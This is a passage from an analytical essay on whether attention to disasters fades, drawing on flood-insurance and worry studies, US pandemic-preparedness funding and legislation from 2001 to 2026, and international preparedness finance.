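The rise is surprising because most American communities have decades of flood records and publicly available maps of the flood plain. One more flood should hardly change a well-informed person's estimate. To explain both the jump and the decline, Gallagher used a model in which old evidence counts for less:

belief = (*a* + sum of *d*ᵏ over past floods) / (*a* + *b* + sum of *d*ᵏ over all past years)

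Here *k* is the number of years that have passed, so this year has a weight of 1, last year a weight of *d*, and the year before that *d*². *a* and *b* represent the household's starting belief, as though it had already seen *a* years with a flood and *b* years without. The household gives every year on record equal weight if *d* is 1, and gradually forgets older years if *d* is below 1.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that *a* is 1 and *b* is 49, so the household starts out believing the chance of a flood is 2% a year. If *d* is 0.8, the weights of all past years in a long record add up to 5, which makes the denominator 55. With no flood on record, the belief is 1/55, or 1.8%. In a flood year it doubles to 2/55, or 3.6%. The flood's weight shrinks to 0.33 after five years and 0.11 after ten.

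The right-hand column of the table shows the beliefs of a household that starts from the same point but has perfect memory, so it has 50 years of records when the flood comes.

| | With forgetting (*d* = 0.8) | With perfect memory (*d* = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| No flood on record | 1.8% | 1.0% |
| Year of the flood | 3.6% | 2.0% |
| Five years later | 2.4% | 1.9% |
| Ten years later | 2.0% | 1.8% |

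Both households double their estimate, because neither had a flood on record before. After ten years, the forgetful household has kept about a tenth of the increase, while the household with perfect memory has kept about four-fifths. In a town with several earlier floods, the household with perfect memory would also have raised its estimate by less initially.

Gallagher ran both versions on the actual floods from 1958 to 2007. The version with perfect memory could not reproduce both the size of the jump and the speed of the decline. Among the versions that fitted acceptably, the best always had *d* below 1.

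This doesn't prove that individuals forget. The insurance records are community totals, so they don't identify who let a policy lapse. People also move, and newcomers may know only about the floods since they arrived. When Gallagher built an average migration rate of 5.5% a year into the model, some versions without forgetting also fitted. Purchases fell back faster in growing communities, which have more newcomers, than in shrinking ones. But if newcomers explained the pattern, counties with a lot of migration should also have reacted more strongly to floods than counties with little, and they did not. The availability heuristic could also produce the same curve without any learning.

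If officials forget an outbreak, reminding them might help. But a ministry could also lose its knowledge of the outbreak through ordinary staff turnover, even if everyone who lived through it still remembers it.

People don't always discount evidence in this way. In a blog post about the study, Gallagher contrasts floods with a cluster of childhood cancers. An earlier study had examined the cluster's effect on house prices, and the model with perfect memory fit that data. The cancer cases all occurred within three years, while a town's floods are spread over decades, and Gallagher suggests that homeowners find it harder to use information from many years ago.

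### Whether governments reform after disasters

Households and voters affect preparedness mainly through their influence on governments. *Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change* (Nohrstedt, Mazzoleni and colleagues, 2021) tested whether disasters lead to better policy in 85 countries that reported their progress under the Hyogo Framework, a 2005 United Nations agreement on reducing disaster risk. Governments scored themselves from 1 to 5 on 22 activities, such as early warning, education and preparedness. The researchers compared the change in each country's average score between 2007–2011 and 2011–2015 with the number and severity of the disasters that struck it in the first period. They measured severity against the country's own history, since a storm that is routine in one place may be exceptional in another.

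About three-quarters of the countries reported some improvement, but those with more frequent or more severe disasters did not improve more and, if anything, improved slightly less. The result held for deaths, economic losses and the number of people affected, and it did not change after adjusting for national income or starting scores. Japan reported no change after the 2011 earthquake and tsunami. Chile, another rich country with exceptional losses in those years, reported one of the largest improvements in the sample, at 0.85 points.

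This finding fits poorly with the panic-and-neglect account, in which a surge comes before the decline. It fits better with Birkland's expectation that disasters would change policy only where organised experts were ready with proposals. An average across 85 countries can hide such cases, and Chile may be one.

The scores are a weak measure, however, because officials graded their own governments and may have understood the scale differently from country to country. Nohrstedt and colleagues argue that officials had little reason to inflate the scores, since no money or penalty depended on them. The timing is a more serious problem. If a government suffered a flood in 2008 and reformed in 2009, the reform would have raised its score in the first period, making it part of the starting point rather than the improvement. A reform that passed quickly and then weakened would even appear as a decline.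 The study is therefore better evidence against slow, lasting improvement than against a short burst of activity.

As a partial exception, scores for preparedness and for treating disaster risk as a national priority, two of the five policy areas, tended to rise more after disasters with larger economic losses. This isn't strong evidence, because the result depended on which earlier years the researchers used as the baseline, but these two areas are the closest to pandemic preparedness.

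### Whether one danger displaces another

A government may also neglect one danger because it is busy with another. Federal spending on preparedness for natural disasters fell from $1.59 per person in the three years before the 2000 election to $0.53 in the three years before the 2004 election. If grants to fire departments are included, which mostly concerned terrorism, spending rose to $3.55. Healy and Malhotra attribute the fall to the change in priorities after 11 September 2001.

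The psychologist Elke Weber proposed the "finite pool of worry" hypothesis, which holds that people have a limited capacity for worry, so when they become more worried about one threat they worry less about others. It got some support from studies of the recession that began in 2008, which found that concern about climate change fell in both Britain and the United States. COVID-19 offered a stronger test because it was sudden, it frightened almost everyone, and climate change had not caused it.

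Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of "finite pool of worry" and COVID-19 on UK climate change perceptions*, surveyed 2,777 British residents in April 2019 and questioned 1,858 of them again in June 2020, about three months into lockdown. Questioning the same people twice avoids mistaking differences between samples for changes of opinion. Answers to three of four questions about how serious climate change was did not change significantly. On the fourth, about the threat to "you and your family", the average fell by 0.10 on a five-point scale. Belief that climate change was real rose very slightly. When asked which was the bigger threat to the future of the world, 55% said climate change and 33% said COVID-19.

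By contrast, attention to climate change fell. The share of British tweets that mentioned "climate" dropped by more than half, from 0.145% in the year before March 2020 to 0.064% in the months that followed.

Sisco, Constantino and colleagues (2023), in *Examining evidence for the finite pool of worry*, found the same division between worry and attention when they combined surveys with counts of tweets and news stories about several threats in the United States, Italy and China. As worry about COVID-19 rose, attention to climate change fell but worry about it did not. A large American survey that followed the same people over time gave the same result. In an earlier poster on the research, Sisco (2020) reported that attention to terrorism had also fallen, and suggested that "worry begets worry". The two worries may have risen together because people saw the virus and climate change as related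 problems, but this did not fully explain the pattern. Sisco and colleagues concluded that the pool of attention may be finite, but that there is limited evidence for a finite pool of worry.

This is the most useful result in this group of studies for the claim about catastrophic risk. It shows salience falling over months rather than years, while people's own assessment of the danger stays about the same. Hilgartner and Bosk's idea that problems compete for limited space fits this result well. Downs's explanation, that people lose interest as they discover what a solution would cost, doesn't seem necessary, since the cost of climate policy had not suddenly become clearer in March 2020.

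The studies disagree. *Beyond the finite pool of worry* (Błaszczyk and Dyczek, 2025) reviews pandemic studies that found a small fall in climate concern in Norway but a rise in several other European countries. A 2025 review, *Climate Anxiety in Perspective*, calls the evidence mixed and cites research in which worry about climate change fell during armed conflicts. Some of the disagreement may come from what researchers measured. Evensen and colleagues asked mainly whether climate change was real and serious, and people can still believe that while feeling less anxious about it. Evensen and colleagues also note that large climate protests and the Australian wildfires took place in the fourteen months between their surveys, which could have raised concern and hidden a fall.

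The recession studies may differ from the pandemic ones for another reason. Evensen and colleagues suggest that by 2020 climate change had become a permanent worry for many British people, which it had not been a decade earlier. If they are right, a newer concern such as AI might be easier to displace than climate change was.

Błaszczyk and Dyczek studied the same question among people under much greater strain. Their interviewers telephoned 2,014 adults in Ukraine in September and October 2023, and 52% said the war had changed their lives completely. Even so, about 49% were rather or very worried that they would experience bad weather linked to climate change within three years. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that people have a very small capacity for worry. But the survey can't establish whether worry had fallen, because no matching survey was done before the invasion.

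Support for a policy can also fall while worry about the problem stays steady. Błaszczyk and Dyczek describe an experiment by Genschel and colleagues, who showed Europeans different messages about climate policy. Messages that mentioned COVID-19 or Russian military aggression reduced support for the policies, compared with a message about climate alone. A politician who follows public support could therefore set climate policy aside during another crisis, even if voters are as worried about the climate as before.

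### From local floods to global catastrophes

Most of these designs need a group that the disaster missed, and a pandemic on the scale of COVID-19 leaves no such group, at least within one country. A national vaccine stockpile also protects every county, so Healy and Malhotra's method, which removes anything that all counties share in an election year, could not detect any electoral reward for it. The method also could not detect a reward for an office that tests AI models.

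Healy and Malhotra's estimates fit the largest disasters badly. Hurricane Katrina struck after their data end, and the federal government delivered more than $94.8 billion in relief to the Gulf Coast. By their estimates, that relief should have helped the Republicans, who instead lost heavily in 2006 and 2008. Healy and Malhotra suggest that voters remembered coverage of the bungled early response rather than the money that came later. The Iraq war and the financial crisis surely hurt the party as well. Still, it would be unwise to assume that voters respond to a catastrophe as they do to an ordinary flood, only more strongly.

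The frequency of disasters matters at least as much as their scale. The median county in Gallagher's data had three major floods in 18 years, so a new one often came before the effect of the last had worn off. With *d* at the illustrative value of 0.8, an event keeps about a quarter of its original weight after six years and about 0.1% after thirty, and severe pandemics can be more than thirty years apart. Governments may forget more slowly than households because they have archives and specialist staff, but none of these studies estimated how quickly governments forget.

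People should also learn more from a rare disaster than from a common one. In a town with fifty years of flood records, one more flood should barely change the estimated risk, so returning to the old estimate does little harm. There are far fewer severe pandemics to learn from, so each one should change people's estimates more. A large change of belief after 2020 was therefore easier to justify than a rush to buy insurance after a flood, and forgetting what was learned would be a bigger mistake.

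If a catastrophe has never happened, the number of past floods in the formula is zero, and each quiet year lowers the estimate. With the illustrative numbers, it drifts from 2.0% to 1.8% and can never rise. Someone who judged the danger from AI only by experience would also grow a little less worried every year without a disaster, however capable the models became. Gallagher's television viewers provide the closest evidence in these studies about a warning shot. They responded to a disaster that had happened to other people, but only about a third as much as those people did, and with little regard to whether it was informative about their own risk.

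## American pandemic preparedness, 2001 to 2026

The United States went through several public health alarms before COVID-19, and their aftermath helps show whether what happened after 2020 was unusual. After most of them, Congress passed a law or approved a large sum of money within about a year, but the money then lost value or ran out.

### Earlier rounds

A few weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001, letters containing anthrax spores killed five people in the United States. Congress passed a bioterrorism act in 2002, which greatly expanded grants to state and local health departments. In 2004 it passed the Project BioShield Act, under which the government buys drugs and vaccines for use after an attack. The federal health department's preparedness agency, the Administration for Strategic Preparedness and Response (ASPR), still presents these laws as lessons of 2001 in *Never Forget.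 Always Prepare* (2026).

The main grant programme for health departments shrank slowly, from about $940 million in 2002 to about $675 million in 2019, a fall of roughly half after inflation. Congress never repealed the programme but cut its funding slightly or held it flat in most years, which makes it a clear case of decay. Even so, the 2019 figure was many times what health departments had received for bioterrorism before 2001. Downs expected this pattern, in which spending falls from its peak but stays well above the old level.

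The Ebola epidemic in West Africa produced a shorter cycle. In December 2014 Congress approved about $5.4 billion in emergency money, some of it available for up to five years, and the last large portions expired in 2019, shortly before the first cases of COVID-19. Emergency money is meant to be temporary, so its expiry is weak evidence of neglect. But health departments and foreign partners had used some of it for laboratories and disease monitoring, which they needed every year.

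The most lasting product of these years was the Pandemic and All-Hazards Preparedness Act of 2006. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Pandemic and All-Hazards Preparedness Act* (2025), it was a response to the 2001 attacks, the 2005 hurricanes and fear of an avian influenza pandemic, which did not occur. The act put the health department in charge of the federal medical response to emergencies. It also created the Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA), which pays companies to finish developing vaccines and drugs with little commercial market.

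Congress renewed the act in 2013, after the H1N1 influenza pandemic, and again in 2019, after Ebola and Zika. The 2013 renewal added provisions on the medical needs of children, because H1N1 had mainly affected the young. That meets Birkland's test for learning, since the new policy reflected what had gone wrong. President Trump signed the 2019 renewal, the American Hospital Association reported. Both renewals were late, the first by about eighteen months and the second by about nine, and Congress missed the deadline again in 2023.

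### The requests after COVID-19

President Biden signed the American Rescue Plan in March 2021. The Congressional Research Service's *American Rescue Plan Act of 2021 (P.L. 117-2)* (2021) counts it as the sixth major law in response to the pandemic's health effects. It included $10 billion for preparedness, according to The Hill's *Democrats consider scaling back new funds to fight next pandemic*. At the end of March, Biden proposed another $30 billion over four years to restock the national stockpile of medical supplies, speed up the development of vaccines and treatments, and train staff. Congress never approved that money or any of the larger sums he later requested.

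| When | Proposal | For preparedness | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2021 | American Rescue Plan | $10 billion | Became law |
| March 2021 | American Jobs Plan | $30 billion over four years | No part of it became law |
| September 2021 | White House preparedness plan | About $65 billion over seven to ten years, with $15 billion first | Went into the House bill at about $15 billion |
| September 2021 | First House text of Build Back Better | $15.8 billion | House leaders replaced it |
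| October 2021 | Second House text | $3 billion | Passed the House and died in the Senate |
| March 2022 | Budget request for 2023 | $88.2 billion over five years | Congress did not approve it |
| March 2023 | Budget request for 2024 | $20 billion | Congress did not approve it |

Congress could have provided the $30 billion through either of two bills. The first, a bipartisan infrastructure bill, included none of it. The second was Build Back Better, a package of social and climate spending that Democrats planned to pass through reconciliation, which lets the Senate approve budget measures by simple majority. By the summer of 2021, Democrats were considering only about $5 billion for preparedness in that package. Representative Ritchie Torres, a first-term Democrat from New York, met House leaders to object but did not get a promise of the full amount, according to Bloomberg Government's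 *Democrats Eye More Disease Readiness Funds*.

The White House tried again in early September. BioSpace's *White House Lays Out $65 Billion Pandemic Preparedness Plan* describes a programme that included $24.2 billion for vaccines and $11.8 billion for treatments. Officials likened it to the Moon landings. The plan had some effect at first. That month, the House Energy and Commerce Committee promised more than $15 billion for preparedness in its *Fact Sheet on Key Provisions in the Committee Prints* (2021), and more than $36 billion for the wider public health system, including clinics, hospitals and the training of doctors and nurses.

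The next version, at the end of October, cut most of the preparedness money. Preparedness funding fell from $15.8 billion to $3 billion, and general public health funding fell from $36 billion to $16.2 billion, according to *Public Health Infrastructure and Pandemic Preparedness Provisions* (2021) by KFF, a health policy research organisation. Some reports put preparedness funding in this version at about $10 billion. The Hill's *Critics say Congress falling short on pandemic preparedness* explains that this figure includes the $3 billion plus $7 billion for health departments and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the national public health agency.

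The House passed the bill in November 2021, but Senator Joe Manchin, a Democrat from West Virginia, announced in December that he would not vote for it. Because the Senate was evenly split, his opposition was enough to defeat the bill. Its successor, the Inflation Reduction Act of 2022, kept much of the climate money but included none for pandemics.

In March 2022, after the Omicron wave, Biden made his largest request, for $88.2 billion over five years. ASPR would have received $40 billion to develop and manufacture vaccines, treatments, tests and protective equipment, and CDC $28 billion for laboratories, staff and disease monitoring. The National Institutes of Health would have received $12.1 billion for research and the Food and Drug Administration $1.6 billion, with another $6.5 billion for work abroad. One aim was to have a vaccine within 100 days of identifying a new threat and enough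 doses for every American within 130 days. In the same month, House leaders removed $15.6 billion for the current COVID-19 response from a spending bill because members objected to paying for part of it with unspent aid to states. This made it unlikely that Congress would approve more than five times as much to prepare for future pandemics.

### Whether fading attention explains the cuts

The first cuts to pandemic preparedness funding came while COVID-19 was still spreading, earlier than the usual story of panic and neglect would suggest. On 3 August 2021, as the Delta variant spread, The Fiscal Times' *Is Congress Shortchanging Pandemic Preparedness Funding?* (2021) relayed columnist Catherine Rampell's complaint that legislators still weren't ready to commit the money, even though more than 613,000 Americans had died and cases were rising again. Tom Frieden, who had run the CDC under President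 Obama, told The Hill that "We will not have another moment like this in our lifetimes."

A defender of the fading-attention account could dispute the timing. Senators and the White House agreed on the outline of the infrastructure bill in late June, when American cases were at their lowest since March 2020, and they may have thought the worst was over. The sum in the reconciliation bill also rose and fell roughly with the Delta wave. It was expected to be about $5 billion in early August, rose to $15.8 billion in September, near the wave's peak, and fell to $3 billion in late October, when daily cases had dropped by more than half. Torres himself said that Congress might be suffering from "amnesia about the worst of COVID-19".

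However, COVID-19 was still in the news and killing more than a thousand Americans a day when House leaders published the October text. A simpler explanation may be that Democrats were shrinking the whole bill. Lewis-Burke Associates' *Congress Releases Details of $1.75 Trillion Reconciliation Package* (2021) shows that they had just halved it from $3.5 trillion, dropping paid family leave and free community college. Preparedness would probably have lost money in that negotiation however much attention COVID-19 was getting.

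Still, preparedness lost 81% of its money while the whole package lost 50%, so it must have been an easier target than most. Torres thought it had less organised advocacy than other causes and was less "sexy" than climate change. The October text gave climate programmes $550 billion, about 180 times as much as preparedness, a gap that Fox News' *Build Back Better plan calls for 185 times more spending on climate* pointed out. Common Dreams (2021) similarly contrasted preparedness with proposed dental, hearing and vision benefits for older people, whose large lobby, the AARP, would protest loudly if Democrats dropped those benefits.

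Democrats dropped the dental and vision benefits anyway, so a strong lobby did not guarantee funding. A better comparison is between programs within the public health money. The October text kept the full $7 billion for health departments and CDC, while CDC's separate preparedness money fell by $6.6 billion and ASPR's by $6.7 billion. Every state already has a health department with staff to pay, but a vaccine for a virus that nobody has caught has no such constituency. The difference in cuts fits Patashnik's theory, though one bill is weak evidence for it.

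The most active advocate for preparedness was Guarding Against Pandemics, founded by Gabe Bankman-Fried. The group wanted another $2.5 billion for BARDA. It relied heavily on the fortune of Gabe's brother Sam, whose cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, collapsed in November 2022. Later funding requests therefore had weaker support, for a reason unrelated to memories of COVID-19.

Public opinion does not seem to have been the obstacle. In a poll by Data for Progress, 71% of voters supported the $30 billion. True support may have been lower, because the think tank was working with Guarding Against Pandemics and because people readily approve of spending when a pollster doesn't mention what else the money could buy. But the poll fits Healy and Malhotra's finding that voters don't detectably reward politicians for preparedness. A legislator could cut something most people liked without expecting to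 lose votes.

Backlash against COVID-19 measures is also a poor explanation for the 2021 cuts. Republicans opposed the entire reconciliation package, so Democrats, who had supported most of the restrictions, decided what to put in it.

The failures of 2022 and 2023 fit the explanation of fading attention better, since most Americans had gone back to ordinary life by then. But preparedness had already lost to other priorities during a deadly wave, and the same weaknesses would have been enough to defeat the later requests. In 2021 people were focused on the pandemic they were living through. Little of that attention seems to have carried over to preparing for the next pandemic, so there may not have been much interest in preparedness to fade.

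### The lapse of the preparedness act

Congress was more willing to pass laws that cost little. In December 2022 it passed the PREVENT Pandemics Act, written by the Democratic senator Patty Murray and the Republican Richard Burr. The act gave a permanent legal basis to some programmes that the health department had started during the pandemic, such as CDC's outbreak forecasting. It also created a White House office for pandemic preparedness. The act is evidence that Congress had not lost interest by then, although it didn't include the money Biden had requested.

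The 2006 preparedness act fared worse, with many of its provisions expiring on 30 September 2023. In November more than 100 organisations, including the AHA, asked Congress to renew it for another five years. Committees in both chambers had already approved versions, but they disagreed about how much the act should cover. For example, the Senate version dealt with drug shortages, which the Republican leaders of the House committee thought belonged elsewhere.

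Congress nearly renewed the Pandemic and All-Hazards Preparedness Act (PAHPA) in December 2024 as part of a large spending bill. Murphy (2026), in *The Future of PAHPA and National Public Health Preparedness*, writes that Congress removed the renewal, along with many other provisions, after members of President-elect Trump's transition team complained about the bill's size and scope. She attributes the slow progress before then to the act's length and to Congress prioritizing government funding. Nobody seems to have campaigned against preparedness itself, so the renewal appears to have failed because of fading attention and, finally, a dispute over the larger bill.

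The lapse did limited damage because Congress authorises and funds programmes separately, and it can fund a programme whose authorisation has run out. Most of the expired provisions were authorisations of this kind, and grants to health departments and hospitals continued. A few powers do end on a fixed date, such as the power to reassign some state and local staff temporarily during an emergency. Congress extended seven such provisions until 30 September 2025 through a stopgap law. Expired authorisations mainly leave companies and health departments less sure that the programmes will continue, which matters to a company deciding whether to spend years on a vaccine that only the government will buy.

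On 24 November 2026 Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Neal Dunn, a Republican, introduced a new version in the House. Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Trahan Dunn Introduce The Protecting Americans from All-Hazards Preparedness Act* (2026) cites measles, influenza and new Ebola outbreaks as reasons to act. The sponsors had little time, because bills that have not passed when a Congress ends in early January must be reintroduced in the next one. By then renewal was more than three years overdue, about twice as long as the delay before the 2013 renewal.

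### The White House office

The White House has set up and closed pandemic units before. In 2018 Trump disbanded one in the National Security Council, the president's staff for security policy, and he drew heavy criticism for it when COVID-19 arrived. Biden restored the unit. Congress tried to make another closure harder by creating the Office of Pandemic Preparedness and Response Policy in a statute.

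Congress did not give the office its own budget. Goodman, in *Trump administration sidelines key pandemic preparedness office*, reports that its first director, the retired Air Force general Paul Friedrichs, estimated that it needed about $6.8 million to do everything the law required, a tiny sum beside the $88.2 billion request. All the staff were on loan from other organisations, which kept paying them. This made the office easy to empty, because its staff had other jobs to return to.

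Accounts of the office's size differ. *The White House Is Back in the Pandemic Preparedness Game. Barely*, published by the Washington news site NOTUS, says the office peaked at 15 employees in 2024. Goodman, who drew on several insiders, gives about 20, and an official who helped Friedrichs lead the office writes in Think Global Health that it had more than 20 experts. About 20 is the better figure because it is supported by two separate sources, one of whom helped lead the office. NOTUS may have counted staff differently or at another time.

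For about a year the office coordinated the federal response to bird flu in dairy cattle. Its officials held calls with the health and agriculture agencies, daily at first and weekly by the end, and wrote a playbook for biological emergencies. They also worked on a contract with Moderna for a vaccine in case the virus began to spread between people.

The second Trump administration inherited six of the pandemic office's staff in January 2025. A few weeks later only one was due to remain, and by the end of June none did. Gerald Parker, a veterinarian with long experience in government, was senior director for biosecurity and pandemic response at the National Security Council, according to both Goodman and Think Global Health. He never directed the pandemic office, although several news organisations reported that he had become its director and NOTUS still describes him as the person appointed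 to lead it. The confusion is understandable, because an order signed on Trump's first day gave the office's director a seat on the council, and Senator Murray complained that Trump had moved the office there. Parker resigned in July 2025, which left the council's own biosecurity team empty too. The pandemic office had no staff until the administration appointed one official to it in July 2026.

Trump said in April 2024 that he expected to disband the office, arguing that it was expensive and that pandemics are hard to predict. He couldn't abolish it without Congress, but he could leave it empty, so the vacancies are better described as a policy reversal than as decay. The White House says that three of its councils share the work. Raj Panjabi, who held the biosecurity post on the National Security Council under Biden, saw some advantage in moving the work to that council, because it is good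 at getting decisions made. His argument was reasonable while Parker and his team were in place, but became weak once they left.

### The cancellations of 2025

In March 2025 the health department cancelled grants that CDC had made to states and localities during the pandemic, an estimated loss of $11.4 billion (Abramsky 2026, *Experts Sound the Alarm*). The department justified the cancellation by saying that the pandemic was over and Americans had moved on years before. About half the states sued, and in May a federal judge ordered the department to keep paying them while the case continued, so the final loss may be smaller.

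This was a reversal, because officials withdrew money before it was due to run out. But it also resembled the end of the Ebola supplement, because Congress had approved the money for an emergency and states would soon have had to manage without it. Some of it paid for COVID-19 testing and vaccination, which a government might reasonably cut back, but some paid for laboratories and disease monitoring, which are useful in any outbreak. The department's explanation is the best evidence that fading attention played some part in 2025, because officials justified the decision by citing the public's loss of interest.

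The health department also turned against messenger RNA, the technology behind the Pfizer and Moderna vaccines. Such vaccines give the body instructions for making a harmless piece of a virus, and manufacturers can adapt them quickly to a new virus. Moderna's $590 million bird flu contract was under review by February 2025, and the department cancelled it in May, calling the technology under-tested. In August it began winding down 22 other messenger RNA projects, worth almost $500 million. The health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., said that the vaccines did not protect well against upper airway infections such as COVID-19 and influenza, and that the department would favour other types.

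These cancellations were reversals too, and there is no sign that inattention caused them. Kennedy had opposed COVID-19 vaccines for years, and the subject was important to him and many of his supporters. His stated reason is partly right, because protection against infection fades within months. But the vaccines were much better at preventing severe illness and death, which matters most early in a pandemic, and other types of vaccine usually take longer to adapt. Trump's first administration had paid for much of the vaccines' development in 2020, so the cancellations also broke with one of his own successes.

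The third group of cuts was to foreign aid. The administration dismantled USAID, the agency that ran most American aid and helped other countries detect and contain outbreaks. The official reason was that large portions of its spending did not align with "core national interests" (Kandasamy, 2026, *How Are We Preparing For the Next Pandemic?*). In March 2025 the administration said it had cancelled 83% of the agency's programmes, about 5,200 contracts, and in July Congress took back about $8 billion in foreign aid it had already approved. Only a small part of the aid in these figures was for pandemic preparedness.

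This was an open reversal, made mainly because the administration objected to foreign aid as a whole. It cut outbreak work along with the rest. The administration then published an "America First Global Health Strategy" that included early detection and containment of outbreaks among its goals. The Center for Global Development, a Washington think tank, saw the strategy as a sign of continued commitment but called the wider cuts "devastating news".

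### Anger at lockdowns and the administration's case

Opposition to COVID-19 measures was organised and effective long before 2025. By September 2021, at least 26 states had passed laws permanently limiting the powers of public health officials, according to Kaiser Health News. Some prevented officials from closing businesses or requiring masks, and others gave legislators control over emergency orders. Legislatures passed most of these laws in early 2021, before the Delta wave, when people were paying close attention to the pandemic and many were angry about how governments had handled it. This fits Baumgartner and Jones's point that a wave of criticism can destroy a policy, and Price-Smith and Porecca's view that the fearful phase of an outbreak can produce measures that people resent.

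The anger had serious grounds. Long school closures set children back, and some restrictions continued after the evidence for them had weakened. Some people lost their jobs because of vaccine mandates, and in January 2022 the Supreme Court blocked a federal rule that would have required vaccination or regular testing at large employers. An administration that thinks the public health agencies caused much of the harm has a reason not to restore them to their former strength.

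In 2026, a White House spokesperson told NOTUS that the health agencies were applying the lessons of a "damaging Biden approach of prolonged lockdowns and vaccine mandates". Officials have also cited the WHO's failures during COVID-19 to justify leaving the organisation.

The administration also has its own idea of prevention. In 2025 Trump signed an order that paused "gain-of-function" research, experiments that could make a pathogen more dangerous to people. Many of his officials believe that COVID-19 escaped from a laboratory. On that view, restricting such work might prevent more deaths than a new vaccine programme, so it is hard to call the order neglect. But the order gave officials up to 180 days to issue new rules for researchers, and they still had not done so in July 2026, more than a year later. A former official blamed constant turnover among the people responsible.

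Another order, Executive Order 14239, shifts responsibility for preparedness to states and localities. According to Murphy, states would have to judge their own readiness, including their supplies of protective equipment and medicines. This resembles what Bauer and Knill call arena shifting. The shift has some justification, because conditions differ from state to state and most emergency response is local. But in the same month, the administration tried to cancel billions of dollars in grants to states, and no single state could sensibly pay to develop a vaccine for the whole country.

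The case is weakest where it moves from lockdowns to preparedness in general. Governments used lockdowns largely because they had no vaccine and too few tests, so someone who never wants another lockdown has good reason to support quicker vaccines and earlier detection, which were among the things the administration cut. The stated reasons for the individual cancellations also varied, and most of them did not mention lockdowns. Anger about COVID-19 probably made the cuts easier, and it helped bring Kennedy to office, but it was only one of several causes. Before taking the job, he had also said he wanted to shift federal research from infectious disease to chronic conditions, a priority that a health secretary could have without any grievance about 2020.

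### What Congress still funds

The regular preparedness budget held up much better than the requests, the White House office or the grants. For fiscal year 2026, which began in October 2025, Trump proposed eliminating some of ASPR's programmes and moving others elsewhere. According to JD Supra's *U.S. House Releases Consolidated Appropriations Act, 2026*, Congress instead gave the agency about $3.7 billion and CDC about $9.2 billion, close to their previous levels. The House bill for 2027 would give ASPR $3.648 billion, about $44 million (1%) less, according to NACCHO, which represents local health departments. KFF reports that funding for CDC's work abroad would stay at $693 million.

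Preparedness is better off than before COVID-19 in at least one respect, its funding. BARDA's annual budget rose from about $560 million in 2020 to just over $1 billion in 2024, and the budget of the national stockpile rose from about $705 million to $980 million. Both increases were well above inflation. They were small compared with what Biden requested, but spending did not simply return to its old level.

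Members of Congress may not have been thinking about pandemics in particular when they protected this money. The Congressional Research Service's *Labor, Health and Human Services, and Education* shows that in the same 2026 law they rejected a request to cut the Labor Department's discretionary budget by a third, so they seem to have been defending existing programmes in general. The House bill for 2027 is a little more encouraging, since it would end $793 million of domestic HIV prevention and research at CDC but barely change ASPR's funding.

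Level funding loses value to inflation each year, as the grants of 2002 did. It also doesn't guarantee that an administration will spend the money as Congress intended. Congress had already funded the grants that the health department cancelled in March 2025.

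## Pandemic preparedness outside the United States

The American cuts of 2025 followed a change of president, so they can't show whether preparedness would have weakened without one. Other governments went through the same pandemic and made many of the same promises. They have since agreed on new international law and set up a fund, but they have paid in far less than they said preparedness required.

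### What governments promised and paid

In 2021 the G20's panel on pandemic finance asked for an extra $15 billion a year in international funding. *Closing the Deal* (2026), a critical review from the University of Leeds by von Agris, Brown and colleagues, reports that the panel put the total need, including countries' own spending, at $34 billion a year or more. The WHO and the World Bank estimated a similar total of $31.1 billion, and G20 leaders endorsed the estimates in 2022. By comparison, the world spends about $3.9 billion a year on malaria.

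The main new channel for international money is the Pandemic Fund, which opened in 2022 and is administered by the World Bank. It helps poorer countries pay for disease surveillance, laboratories and trained staff. The fund's *2nd Progress Report Executive Summary* (2026) lists $1.4 billion in grants over three rounds, for 67 projects in 128 countries. That total is less than a tenth of what the panel wanted for a single year, and countries applied for more than six times as much as the fund had to give. The fund also says its grants attracted over $10 billion from other sources, but it is hard to know how much of that governments and development banks would have spent anyway.

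The Pandemic Fund's grants have not shrunk as COVID-19 has receded. The first two rounds totaled $885 million, and the third, approved in February 2026, was $499.6 million (Pandemic Fund, 2026). Raising money has been harder. Devex's *Pandemic Fund secures nearly half of its $2 billion target* reported that the fund sought at least $2 billion in 2024 but had pledges of only $982 million after its main event that year. Since a fund can keep making grants from earlier contributions for a while, weak fundraising may affect its grants only later.

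The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), a partnership of governments and foundations that pays for vaccine development, has also had trouble raising money. At a London conference in March 2022, it sought $3.5 billion for five years of work and received pledges of $1.5 billion. Business Standard's *Anti-vaccine sentiment threatens pandemic preparedness* (2026) reported that CEPI's plan for 2027–2031 costs $3.6 billion and that it already had $1.1 billion. In May 2026 the European Commission committed up to €73.7 million for 2026 and 2027, according to WAM's *European Commission commits €74 million for international coalition to strengthen global health* (2026). In September CEPI (2026) announced $240 million, almost all of it from Norway and Britain. This was less than a tenth of the $2.5 billion it still needed. The 2026 drive was at an earlier stage than the previous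 one was at the time of the London conference, so the totals are not directly comparable.

CEPI has also had to make up for some American cuts. In December 2025 it put $54.3 million into Moderna's bird flu vaccine after the United States cancelled its own funding.

Some of the decline began before Donald Trump returned to office. *Geopolitical Risk is Undermining Global Pandemic Preparedness* (Cullinan, 2026) describes a report on the "100 Days Mission", the goal of having tests, treatments and vaccines within 100 days of identifying a new threat. The report found that investment in research on these products kept falling through 2024, most steeply for treatments. Part of that fall must come from the end of emergency COVID-19 research, which was spending on the response to that pandemic. The loss still matters for preparedness if the same laboratories and companies would have worked on the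 next virus.

The WHO's funding fell later and more sharply. In May 2025 its member states approved a budget for 2026–27 more than a fifth below the one its staff had first proposed, mainly because they expected to lose American contributions. They also agreed to raise their compulsory fees by 20%, which suggests they had not simply lost interest. Development assistance has also fallen, to levels not seen since 2009, according to the Global Preparedness Monitoring Board's *The world is on the edge of even greater pandemic damage* (2026). *Financial Boost For Global Health On Sidelines Of UN General Assembly* (Cullinan, 2026) cites a projection that health aid may be more than 25% below its 2024 level by 2030. Most health aid pays for things other than pandemic preparedness, such as HIV treatment, but the clinics and laboratories it supports are often the first to notice an outbreak.

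### New rules and an unfinished treaty

Governments did better at making law. In 2024 they added a new top alert level, the "pandemic emergency", to the International Health Regulations, the binding rules under which countries report outbreaks to the WHO. Von Agris and colleagues note, however, that the new alert has no legal effect beyond that of the older international emergency, and that governments dropped a proposal to make the WHO's recommendations binding during emergencies. The amendments took effect in September 2025, although the United States rejected them.

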